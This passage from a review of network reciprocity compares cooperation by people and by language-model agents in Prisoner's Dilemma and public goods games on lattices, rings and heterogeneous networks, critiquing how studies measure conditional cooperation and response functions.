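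In the simulations, fixed neighbours raised cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6 and each player had two neighbours (k = 2). This advantage shrank as k grew, and fixed neighbours made little difference when b/c was 2. Cooperators also formed clusters in roughly the same cases where fixed neighbours raised cooperation, even though no player copied another.

The model shows that the pattern Rand and colleagues found can arise without imitation, but not that people learn this way. Ezaki and Masuda chose the parameters rather than fitting them to the participants' moves. They tried only two values of b/c, so their results cannot show that the threshold is at b/c = k. With a b/c of 2, they found only a marginal benefit, whereas Li and colleagues later found a large one at the same effective ratio.

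### A separate answer for each neighbour

In the experiments with people, participants had to make the same move towards all their neighbours. This rule may itself have weakened reciprocity, because participants could not single out a defector. *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* points out that models of network reciprocity typically assume the same rule.

*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* drops this assumption in a theoretical model. A cooperator who meets a defector stops playing with that neighbour for a while but continues with the others. She later tries again in case the neighbour has changed. From time to time, each player chooses between cooperating and always defecting by working out which would earn more over the coming rounds.

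If players look very far ahead, a player with k neighbours, of whom m cooperate, chooses cooperation when

b/c > 1 + (k/m) × q/(1 − q).

Here q is the long-run chance that a neighbour who always defects exploits her in a given round. It is small if players rarely change strategy, because cooperators then wait longer before they try a defector again. If players reconsider every ten rounds on average, q is about 0.28. The ratio b/c must then exceed 2.6 if one of four neighbours cooperates, and 4.1 if one of eight does.

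A player with more neighbours thus needs a higher benefit if only one of them cooperates, which resembles the b/c > k rule. But the condition depends on the share of neighbours who cooperate, not their number. If half of them cooperate, the required b/c is about 1.8 whether the player has four neighbours or eight. So having more neighbours is not in itself an obstacle once cooperation is common.

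The model relies on direct reciprocity on every link. If cooperators could not stop playing with defectors, or if players looked only one round ahead, defection would always have the higher payoff. The model does not explain the experiments with people, because nobody in them could refuse to play with a particular neighbour. But it suggests that results from games with one move for all neighbours may not apply to games with a separate move for each.

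### Why shape is the contrast that disappears

When everyone has the same number of neighbours, the shape of the graph can affect a player only if influence travels further than one step. Suri and Watts looked for such influence by placing their generous programs in adjacent pairs. People two steps away from the programs gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games, so the generosity did not spread.

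The responses measured in Aragón suggest why. As in the simulations of moody players, people responded to their neighbours' cooperation in opposite ways after cooperating and after defecting, and the two responses partly cancelled out. On the lattice, with 37 per cent cooperating, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of neighbours who cooperated would have lowered cooperation in the next round by about half a percentage point. Influence this weak dies out almost immediately on any graph.

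Conditional play can create the effects seen in the other two contrasts instead of cancelling them, because people who keep the same neighbours can reward one another directly, and each move has more weight when a player has fewer neighbours. Experiments with people have shown that conditional play cancels the effect of graph shape, but only on graphs with about three to five neighbours per player. None of these experiments compared shapes at a uniform k = 2 with a high benefit, where Rand and colleagues saw cooperators form lasting clusters.

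## Do language models answer cooperation with cooperation?

Whether a graph can affect cooperation among language models depends on how they respond to their neighbours' moves. Researchers have measured this response mostly in pairs and small groups, without a graph. Most of the recent models cooperate less after a partner defects, but the size of this drop varies greatly between models, and some mainly repeat their own last move.

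A high cooperation rate does not show that a model cooperates conditionally. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated in nearly every round for long stretches. Unconditional cooperators would do this, but so would two tit-for-tat players who both start by cooperating. Researchers can tell the two types apart only if partners sometimes defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) therefore tests every model against the same 13 scripted opponents, including one that always does the opposite of the model's last move.

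Many recent studies use small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. None of the studies described here tests the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Early models against scripted opponents

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2022 and 2023 in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 0. The table shows how often each model cooperated with three scripted opponents.

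| Model | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent defects once, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 2 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| text-davinci-003 | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| text-davinci-002 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only GPT-4 cooperated more with an opponent that always cooperated than with one that always defected. When an opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in all nine. Text-davinci-003 did the opposite of conditional cooperation: it exploited the opponent that always cooperated and cooperated more with the one that always defected. The other three models behaved much the same towards every opponent.

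GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues relabelled the options or changed the cover story. But it started to cooperate again when they told it in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes. When they instead told it that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points.

The amount of history in the prompt can also affect whether a model cooperates. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2 play 100 rounds against an opponent who always defected. It switched to defection after five to ten rounds. If the prompt listed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting, but if the prompt listed the whole game, it gradually returned to cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. The same model could therefore look like a conditional or an unconditional cooperator, depending on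 the prompt. The length of the history did not have this effect on Llama 3 or GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 was much slower to start defecting.

### Recent models in pairs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the older GPT-4o and several recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). Every model was matched with every other. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2. If nobody cooperates, everybody earns 1 point per round, and each cooperative move adds 1 point to the pair's total. Average earnings per round therefore equal 1 plus the cooperation rate, so an average of 1.77 means that players cooperated 77 per cent of the time.

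| Condition | Average earnings | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 1.10 | 10% |
| Same partner every round | 1.77 | 77% |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's past games | 1.41 | 41% |
| The same, plus records of the partner's earlier partners | 1.36 | 36% |

In the single-round game, the recent models almost always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The recent models often cooperated when they kept the same partner across rounds. Defection in a single-round game is not evidence against conditional cooperation, because there is no earlier move to respond to.

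With changing partners, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This second result may reflect a decline in cooperation over time rather than a lack of conditional cooperation, because partners had no record only in the first round.

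Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) instead asked models to write complete strategies, which a model then turned into computer programs. Each model wrote 25 cooperative, 25 neutral and 25 aggressive strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. The table shows the results of matches without random errors.

| Model | Cooperative strategies against each other | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative |
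|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The last two columns differ by only 0.1 percentage points, or one round in 1,000. This would happen if the cooperative program opened with cooperation, the aggressive one opened with defection, and one of them then matched the other's behaviour. The large differences between models probably reflect how aggressive the opponents were rather than how forgiving the cooperative strategies were. Neutral strategies cooperated with aggressive ones at almost the same rates as cooperative strategies did.

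All four models can therefore write conditional strategies for pairs without being told to cooperate, but they might not follow such a strategy when choosing one move at a time. Researchers use written strategies partly because models that choose individual moves can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies them.

### What can ten rounds reveal about a strategy?

When a model chooses each move separately, researchers have to infer its strategy from the moves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each model played a copy of itself. They compared every player's moves with four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good outcome and switches after a bad one.

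Several strategies often fit a player's moves. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, each could be following any of the four strategies except "always defect". When no strategy fits exactly, a neural network trained on simulated players picks the most similar one.

| Label | Only this strategy fits | Several fit | None fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Always defect | 35.6% | 0% | 64.4% |
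| Tit-for-tat | 5.4% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |

So almost all the players labelled tit-for-tat had broken its rule at least once. The network is also less accurate when players deviate often. It identified 98 per cent of simulated players correctly when they made few or no errors, but only 81 per cent when they made the wrong move a fifth of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano deviated from the nearest strategy about that often, so their labels are the least reliable.

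Han, Huynh and colleagues therefore treat a label as showing only that an agent's play resembles a strategy. An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), used a similar classifier on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, but made the stronger claim that its labels showed "behavioural intentions". An agent's probability of cooperating after each combination of moves is more useful than either kind of label for predicting how it will play on a graph.

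### Are language models moody?

Han, Huynh and colleagues also estimated those probabilities in the payoff-scaling study, so theirs is the closest of these studies to a test of moodiness in pairs. They report the average effects of the player's own last move and the partner's last move, and the interaction between them. If all three use the same scale, adding the interaction to the partner's average effect gives the partner's effect on players who just cooperated, and subtracting it gives the effect on players who just defected. The table shows the results in percentage points.

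| Model | Effect of having cooperated oneself | Effect of partner's cooperation on players who just cooperated | Effect of partner's cooperation on players who just defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +29 | +42 | +7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +28 | +19 | +9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +57 | +19 | +15 |
| Grok 4.20 | +69 | +20 | +18 |
| Qwen3 235B | +75 | −18 | −1 |

Of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded most strongly to its partner's moves and came closest to the "moody" conditional cooperation seen in people. Its partner's move mattered a lot after it had cooperated and little after it had defected. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 responded weakly to their partners' moves, while Qwen3 235B mostly repeated its own previous move. Qwen and Grok often made the same choice, whether cooperation or defection, throughout a game.

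Clusters of cooperators do not change average cooperation on a regular graph when moody players respond equally strongly after cooperating and after defecting. The last two columns show these two responses, which differ by about 1 point for Grok and about 4 points for Gemini, but by 34 points for Claude. Each model was responding to a single partner, however, and might respond differently to several neighbours at once.

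Some of the apparent persistence arises because the estimates combine agents told they were cooperative with agents told they were selfish. Strangely, in games where some penalty exceeded 1, Qwen cooperated 68 percentage points more often when told it was selfish than when told it was cooperative. With average cooperation of 45 per cent and equal numbers of each type, the agents told they were selfish would cooperate 79 per cent of the time and the others 11 per cent. Even if no agent responded to earlier rounds, those who had just cooperated would then do so again 71 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had just defected. That difference of 47 points is well over half of the 75 measured for Qwen.

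Claude's cooperation differed by only 21 points between the two instructions at those payoff scales, and the same calculation gives a difference of 4 points. Claude's moodiness is therefore harder to explain this way, although the data also combine games in five languages and with ten payoff scales.

The models' cooperation rates changed with the payoff scale, even though multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok's rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent, and the other four models' rates varied by 8 to 24 points. A response function measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another version of the same game. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring responses on the graphs themselves.

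### From one partner to several

Two-player games show how a model responds when all or none of its partners cooperated, but not when only some did. A player with several neighbours might cooperate if at least one of them cooperated, only if all of them did, or with a probability equal to the share who did. With a single partner, all three rules amount to tit-for-tat. If each player has four neighbours and 40 per cent of the population, chosen at random, cooperates, the first rule produces 87 per cent cooperation in the next round, the second 3 per cent and the third 40 per cent.

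In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write 512 strategies from a "Collective" perspective, such as altruistic or prosocial, and 512 from a "Selfish" one. They turned the strategies into programs and tested each one in a four-player public goods game.

In each round, zero to three of the other players can cooperate, so there are 5,461 possible histories of up to six rounds, including the empty history before the first move. The researchers ran every program 30 times on each history and recorded how often it cooperated, which they call its behavioural fingerprint.

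| Model | Cooperation by Collective strategies | Cooperation by Selfish strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

On average, the Collective strategies by Claude and GPT were closest to a rule of cooperating when at least one other player had cooperated, whereas Gemini's were closest to requiring all three to have cooperated. The cooperation rates roughly fit these rules, since a player who requires one cooperator would cooperate in about 75 per cent of these histories, and a player who requires three in about 25 per cent. The Selfish strategies mostly defected whatever the others did.

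Willis and colleagues also found that earnings for Claude and GPT fell sharply when only around 40 per cent of a group used Collective strategies. This suggests that many strategies have thresholds, in which case the network's structure could matter. But each model's Collective strategies differed from one another more than fingerprints made of random numbers would, so a single threshold per model describes them only crudely.

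Tewolde and colleagues found much less cooperation in groups of three than in pairs. In their public goods game, cooperation gives the other players twice as much in total as the cooperator gives up, the same ratio as in their Prisoner's Dilemma. Average earnings imply 33 per cent cooperation when the same three players meet repeatedly, compared with 77 per cent in pairs. This may be partly because players in a group cannot single out a defector to punish. But GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before there was anything to punish.

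### Free-riding and fixed habits

Some studies suggest that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and others, in which reasoning models were more likely to free-ride. But in their own single-round games, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-30B also defected. They speculate that companies may now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. Defecting in a single round does not show how a model would respond to cooperative partners in later rounds.

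*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to conditional cooperation. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. The group's target is 120 units in total, or 20 per player if split equally. If the group contributes less than that, everyone loses their remaining units with a given probability.

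GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed between about 18 and 21 units at every positive level of risk. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed about this much when there was no risk and contributing was pointless. Grok 4.20 contributed even more. When models play copies of themselves, a habit of contributing an equal share can therefore look like conditional cooperation.

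The same models largely ignored the incentives, but they did respond to how their partners played. Huynh, Pham and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who always contributed 0, 2 or 4 units. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent.

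Claude contributed more when its partners did, giving about 8 units with partners who gave nothing and 15 with partners who gave the maximum. Qwen contributed less when its partners gave more, about 30 units in the first case and 20 in the second. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen was also slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

However, Claude may have contributed less alongside free riders because the target was out of reach, rather than out of reciprocity. One player cannot reach the target of 120 units alone, and Claude almost entirely stopped contributing once the target became unreachable. A Prisoner's Dilemma has no such target, and cooperating always benefits the neighbours.

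## What happened when language models replaced people on the lattice and the heterogeneous network?

In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reran the Aragón experiment with language models in place of the students. Two of the four researchers, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and Yamir Moreno, had worked on the original, and the team reused its networks and its record of who met whom in every reshuffled round. With fixed neighbours, Llama 4 cooperated at similar levels on the lattice and the heterogeneous network, as people had. But its agents responded to their neighbours differently from people, and with reshuffled neighbours, cooperation differed by 12 percentage points between the two networks. Near-linear conditional play can explain why the network made no difference among people, but it does not fit these results.

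### Picking one model out of nine

The agents played the weak game for as many rounds as the students had, and chose between GREEN and BROWN after seeing their neighbours' last moves and earnings. But they knew less than the students. The organisers in Aragón told the students when their neighbours would start to change, and gave them written instructions to consult during the game. The agents were not told whether their neighbours would stay the same, and their prompts left out the payoff table after the first round. From then on, they had to judge the two colours by the earnings they saw.

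Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the lattice with fixed neighbours. These were three standard Llama models, two DeepSeek models, Qwen3, the compact SmolLM2 and two "abliterated" versions of Llama, which other developers had altered to weaken the effects of alignment training. Cooperation varied widely between models, and the abliterated versions behaved differently from the originals. Qwen3 cooperated most. Llama 4 came closest to the human results, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study.

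With nine models to choose from, at least one is likely to come fairly close to the human cooperation rate even if none of them behaves like people. If the nine rates had been scattered at random between 0 and 100 per cent, the chance of at least one falling within eight points of the human average, about as close as Llama 4 came, would have been 79 per cent. Llama 4's cooperation level on the lattice is therefore weak evidence that language models behave like people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports no such match. Every model it covers either cooperated far more than the 20 to 50 per cent typical of people in Prisoner's Dilemma studies or did not cooperate at all.

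The selection matters less for the results on the heterogeneous network, with reshuffled neighbours, and at the level of individuals, because the researchers did not choose Llama 4 for its behaviour there. But those results come almost entirely from Llama 4. The researchers ran only one other model, Qwen3, on both networks, and they used it to check how much individual agents differed.

### Cooperation on the two networks

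The table shows average cooperation over all rounds.

| Players and neighbours | Lattice | Heterogeneous network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed | 36.8% | 40.5% | 3.7 points |
| Llama 4, fixed | 29.1% | 31.4% | 2.3 points |
| People, reshuffled | 29.2% | 32.2% | 3.0 points |
| Llama 4, reshuffled | 23.8% | 36.1% | 12.3 points |

With fixed neighbours, Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then levelled off on both networks, and the difference between the networks was even smaller than among people. The similar levels persisted when Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated both simulations 20 times. The average of the 20 runs differed from the human curve by 8.8 points per round on the lattice and 9.6 on the heterogeneous network, compared with 8.3 and 9.6 in the single runs.

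Llama 4 matched people less closely than the reported statistics may suggest. Human cooperation stayed between about 30 and 40 per cent for most of the game, so a horizontal line at the human average would probably have been closer to the human curve than Llama 4 was. On the lattice, the correlation between the human and simulated curves was 0.61, but much of this reflects the early decline that both share. The correlation between their round-to-round changes was only 0.28. The researchers also report that "long-run means" differed by at most 0.4 points, and infer that average cooperation was nearly unbiased. But they define the long-run mean as the average change per round, so it cannot reveal a constant gap in the level of cooperation, such as the gaps of 8 and 9 points in the table.

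With reshuffled neighbours, Llama 4 cooperated less than people on the lattice and more than people on the heterogeneous network. The researchers did not repeat this comparison 20 times, but they did run each condition with three personas, which described the agent as a high-school student (the version used for the main results), gave its gender, or did both. Across the three personas, the average distance from the human curve was 7.4 to 7.5 points on the reshuffled lattice and 5.0 to 5.1 points on the reshuffled heterogeneous network, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain the 12-point difference.

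Reshuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators and lasting ties to hubs, so neither can explain the difference. But most agents on the heterogeneous network still have only two neighbours, compared with four on the lattice. The 12-point difference is therefore better described as an effect of how many neighbours agents have than of the graph's shape.

Personas made little difference with fixed neighbours either. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, between 0 and 2 also had little effect on the fixed lattice. The model's cooperation levels do depend on some details of the prompt, though, such as the statement that its neighbours were human.

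### How the agents responded to their neighbours

The researchers measured the agents' response function separately after cooperation and after defection, and compared both curves with the human ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Condition | Error after cooperating | Error after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 35.5 | 17.7 |
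| Lattice, reshuffled | 34.1 | 4.6 |
| Heterogeneous, reshuffled | 21.7 | 10.7 |

These errors are very large, since the human line for the fixed lattice rises by only 12 points after cooperation. According to Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, Llama 4's responses were often steeper than people's and not consistently linear. The 20 repeated runs with fixed neighbours produced nearly the same curves each time, so the irregular shape is a stable feature of the model's play.

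They also report that the response after defection had an "inverted slope" on the lattice. The phrase is ambiguous because the human line already slopes downwards there. It could mean that Llama 4's response rose where the human response fell, or that it fell where one would expect a conditional cooperator's to rise.

A downward slope would be easy to explain. When an agent and all its neighbours defect, the agent earns nothing, and without a payoff table it has good reason to try the other colour. In the weak game, switching also does not lower its payoff. Nobody has tested whether Llama 4 reasons this way.

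The study also reports how often players repeated their last move. Combined with the average cooperation rates, this gives a good estimate of how often they cooperated after cooperating and after defecting. The calculation assumes that players switched from cooperating to defecting about as often as the reverse, which holds to within a few points once the early decline is over.

| Condition | People, after cooperating | People, after defecting | Llama 4, after cooperating | Llama 4, after defecting |
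|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 51% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 53% | 32% | 37% | 29% |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 53% | 19% | 18% | 26% |
| Heterogeneous, reshuffled | 52% | 23% | 42% | 33% |

People were much more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated than if they had just defected. Part of this gap comes from lasting differences between people, and part from the moves that the computer made for slow students. On the fixed lattice, Llama 4 agents show no such gap. They repeated their last move 57.9 per cent of the time, and an agent that cooperated at random in 29.1 per cent of rounds would have repeated its last move 58.7 per cent of the time. In two-player games, Han, Huynh and colleagues found that the choices of all five of their models depended more on the model's own last move than on its partner's. Those were different models with different prompts,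 but the contrast is a reason not to predict play on a graph from play in pairs.

On the fixed lattice, Llama 4's agents responded strongly to their neighbours, although their averages look almost flat. After cooperating, they cooperated again about 23 points less often than people overall, but the size of the gap averaged 39 points across the different shares of cooperating neighbours. If their cooperation rate had been 39 points below the human rate at every share, they would have cooperated only about 10 per cent of the time after cooperating, rather than the actual 28 per cent. Their rate must therefore be far above the human rate at some shares and far below it at others. An abrupt switch between defection and cooperation at a certain number of cooperating neighbours would produce this pattern.

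### How much did individual agents differ?

Some people in Aragón almost always cooperated, and others almost never did. The next table gives the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation expected if every agent cooperated with the same fixed probability in every round.

| Condition | People | Llama 4 | Llama 4, by chance alone |
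|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 17.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 15.8 | 14.8 | 6.5 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 20.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Heterogeneous, reshuffled | 20.9 | 8.9 | 6.3 |

On the fixed lattice, the Llama 4 agents differed in how often they cooperated hardly more than if each had chosen its moves independently at random, with the same probability of cooperating. This is unsurprising, because they all ran the same model with the same instructions and number of neighbours. When neighbours were reshuffled, the agents differed even less than random choice would produce, because they switched moves slightly more often than they would have at random.

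With fixed neighbours, the two networks had similar average cooperation, but the agents on the heterogeneous network differed much more from one another. They also ran the same model with the same instructions, so lasting differences must come from their positions in the network, including how many neighbours they had. The study does not break cooperation down by number of neighbours, but the spread suggests that this number mattered. Among people, the spread was about the same on both networks.

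Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared people and agents using the Wasserstein distance, which in effect ranks each group from least to most cooperative and averages the gaps between them at each rank. On the fixed lattice, the distance was 10.1 points. Simulated players who all cooperated at random with the human average probability were closer to people, at 8.5 points, but they had been given the correct average.

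Independent random choices would give people on the lattice a standard deviation of about 7 points, but the actual figure was 17. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that such choices can largely explain the human variation. The comparison shows only that Llama 4 reproduced human diversity no better than a biased coin. Qwen3's agents also varied less than people on both networks, so the problem is not limited to Llama 4.

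### Adding players who choose at random

Some of the students may have played without a stable strategy. To imitate this, the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the agents with players that cooperated or defected with equal probability in every round. On the fixed lattice, the correlation with the human curve rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the error in the response after cooperating fell from 39.7 to 25.5 points, but the average distance between the two cooperation curves grew slightly, from 8.3 to 9.3 points.

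They chose 20 per cent as an illustration and do not claim that it makes the model behave like people. Their full set of trials supports that caution. The cooperation curve and the spread between individuals matched the human data best when 50 or 60 per cent of the players were random. The error in how often players cooperated again after cooperating kept shrinking up to 90 per cent, where it was only 3.5 points. People who have just cooperated do so again about half the time whatever their neighbours did, and the random players also cooperate half the time. The random players improved the match mainly by diluting Llama 4's responses.

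The same trials suggest that Llama 4 agents responded to their neighbours, cooperating much less when some of them played at random. If the agents had kept cooperating 29 per cent of the time, making 40 per cent of the players random would have brought overall cooperation to about 37 per cent, almost exactly the human average. Instead, the simulated curve differed from the human curve by an average of 7.4 points per round. If it was below the human curve throughout, as it nearly always was without random players, the Llama 4 agents cooperated only about 16 per cent of the time.

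### Can near-linear play explain the similar levels?

Reshuffling prevents cooperators from clustering, so it is a clean test of near-linear play. Cooperation differed by 12.3 points between the two reshuffled networks. It should have been almost equal if all the agents followed the same pair of straight lines, however many neighbours each agent had.

Such a gap could arise if agents cooperated only when at least half of their neighbours had done so. If 30 per cent of players cooperate at random, the chance that at least half of an agent's neighbours cooperate is 35 per cent for an agent with four neighbours and 51 per cent for an agent with two. Agents with this threshold would therefore cooperate more on the heterogeneous network, as Llama 4 did. Its real response is probably more complicated and may depend on the number of cooperating neighbours as well as their share.

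Cooperation levels with fixed neighbours seem to be similar on the two networks because two effects happened to offset each other. Compared with the reshuffled condition, cooperation with fixed neighbours was 5.3 points higher on the lattice and 4.7 points lower on the heterogeneous network, which closed most of the gap between the networks. There is no reason to expect the same balance on a third network or with another model. Among people, similar levels can be explained without such a coincidence, because their responses were weak and roughly linear on both networks.

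Llama 4 may also have copied successful neighbours to some extent. After the first round, earnings were the agents' main clue to what each colour was worth. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues checked whether differences in earnings predicted people's moves, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues do not report this check for the agents, so their results cannot separate imitation from a response to the neighbours' moves.

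A realistic cooperation curve also cannot show how the agents decide, because different rules can produce the same curve. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) accounts for the Aragón data with players who weigh their own earnings against conforming to a norm, which is a different rule from moody conditional cooperation. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that research on cooperation studies the individual mechanism itself, in response to the objection that social science needs only the overall pattern. Predicting how Llama 4 would behave on a new graph also requires knowing its response function.

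Researchers could measure that function directly by repeatedly showing Llama 4 every combination of moves for two, three and four neighbours, varying the earnings separately. They could then check whether simulated players that respond the same way reproduce both the 2-point gap with fixed neighbours and the 12-point gap with reshuffled ones.

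## Does keeping the same neighbours raise cooperation among language models?

Llama 4 cooperated about five points more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones on the lattice, and about five points less on the heterogeneous network. Han and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the ring networks on which Rand and colleagues had found that people cooperate more with fixed neighbours. Neither model cooperated more with fixed neighbours, but probably for different reasons.

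### The ring experiment

Han and colleagues ran two sets of games. In the first, eight agents each had two neighbours (k = 2), either fixed or drawn from a well-mixed population, and b/c was 6. In the second, 25 agents played on rings with fixed neighbours, in all nine combinations of k = 2, 4 or 6 with b/c = 2, 4 or 6. They ran each condition five times. The other settings came from the human experiment, where the small groups played 50 rounds and the large ones 15.

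The prompt followed the instructions given to people, with an added request to pretend to be human. In the dialogue in Han and colleagues' preprint, the agent learns that it will be connected to the same people every round, that the game will last about 15 rounds, and that it should aim for as many points as possible. After each round, it sees every neighbour's move and earnings. People in the 15-round games did not know the length, so the language models had more reason than people did to defect towards the end.

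The article shows most cooperation levels only as curves, so there are few exact figures to compare.

### GPT-3.5 switches back and forth

On the large rings, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 50 per cent of the time in all nine conditions, and no more often when b/c was higher than k. On the small ring with fixed neighbours, its cooperation alternated between high and low from one round to the next. Han and colleagues saw no such alternation among people.

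They conclude that the agents' own behaviour drives the cycle, but the ring games alone cannot show this. If all the agents switch at the same time, an agent that has just cooperated also has neighbours who have just cooperated. It might then defect because of its own last move or theirs.

In a separate test with scripted neighbours, GPT-3.5 cooperated only about half the time even when all four neighbours kept cooperating. An agent that defected whenever its neighbours had cooperated would have defected almost every time. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have largely ignored its neighbours, either alternating between the two moves or choosing at random. Agents that play like this will cooperate at about the same rate on any graph and with any neighbours, fixed or not.

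If GPT-3.5 did alternate, its choices still depended on its own last move, but it was less likely to cooperate after it had just cooperated, whereas people are more likely to.

### GPT-4 responds to k and b/c

GPT-4 cooperated more in the well-mixed population than on the small ring with fixed neighbours. On the large rings, it cooperated a lot when k was 2, especially when b/c was higher than k, but cooperated much less as k increased.

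The effect of k is hard to separate from the effect of the b/c > k rule in these games, because the rule holds in two of the three conditions with k = 2, in one with k = 4 and in none with k = 6. A model that simply cooperated less when it had more neighbours would appear to follow the rule to some extent.

Conditional play could produce such a decline. If each neighbour defects by chance 5 per cent of the time, an agent's chance of seeing at least one defection in a round is 10 per cent with two neighbours, 19 per cent with four and 26 per cent with six. If agents stop cooperating as soon as they see a defection, cooperation would break down sooner on rings with more neighbours, even if the agents ignored the benefits and costs.

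Han and colleagues also describe the cases where b/c equals k inconsistently. They group them in the results with the conditions where cooperation drops sharply, but write in the discussion that GPT-4 tends to establish cooperation whenever b/c is at least k. The inconsistency matters because people cooperated no more when b/c equalled k than when it was lower.

Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators with both models, even when b/c was higher than k. For GPT-3.5 this follows from the rules of the game. If agents ignore their neighbours, cooperators and defectors receive the same benefits on average, but only cooperators pay the cost.

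The result shows that GPT-4's cooperators were not clustered enough to make up for the cost of cooperating. Among people, Rand and colleagues found no significant gap between defectors and cooperators when b/c was higher than k, but their test accounted for the influence that players in the same game have on each other. Han and colleagues report an ordinary t-test, which doesn't account for this and so makes a gap of the same size look more certain. The payoffs are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4's cooperators clustered less than human cooperators did.

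### Replacing cooperating neighbours with defectors

Han and colleagues tested more directly whether agents respond to their neighbours. They gave an agent four neighbours who all cooperated for the first five rounds of a 25-round game, then replaced one, two or three of them with defectors. They ran this test on Claude, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and averaged the results over ten runs.

The main text describes a gradual replacement in three stages, but the figure caption describes three separate tests with one change each. The results and discussion sections also give conflicting accounts of how the models behaved. This conflict appears in both the preprint and the published article.

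| Model | According to the results section | According to the discussion section |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Cooperates a lot at first, and almost never with three defectors | Drifts towards random play, but defects more with more defectors |
| Claude | Same as GPT-4 | Drifts towards random play and apparently stays there |
| Mixtral | Cooperates about half the time at first, and less than half with three defectors | Drifts towards random play, but defects more with more defectors |
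| GPT-3.5 | Same as Mixtral | Soon plays at random and continues to do so |

In both accounts, GPT-4 defects more when more of its neighbours defect, and GPT-3.5 plays close to randomly for much of the game. The accounts differ most on Claude, so this test cannot show whether Claude was a conditional cooperator.

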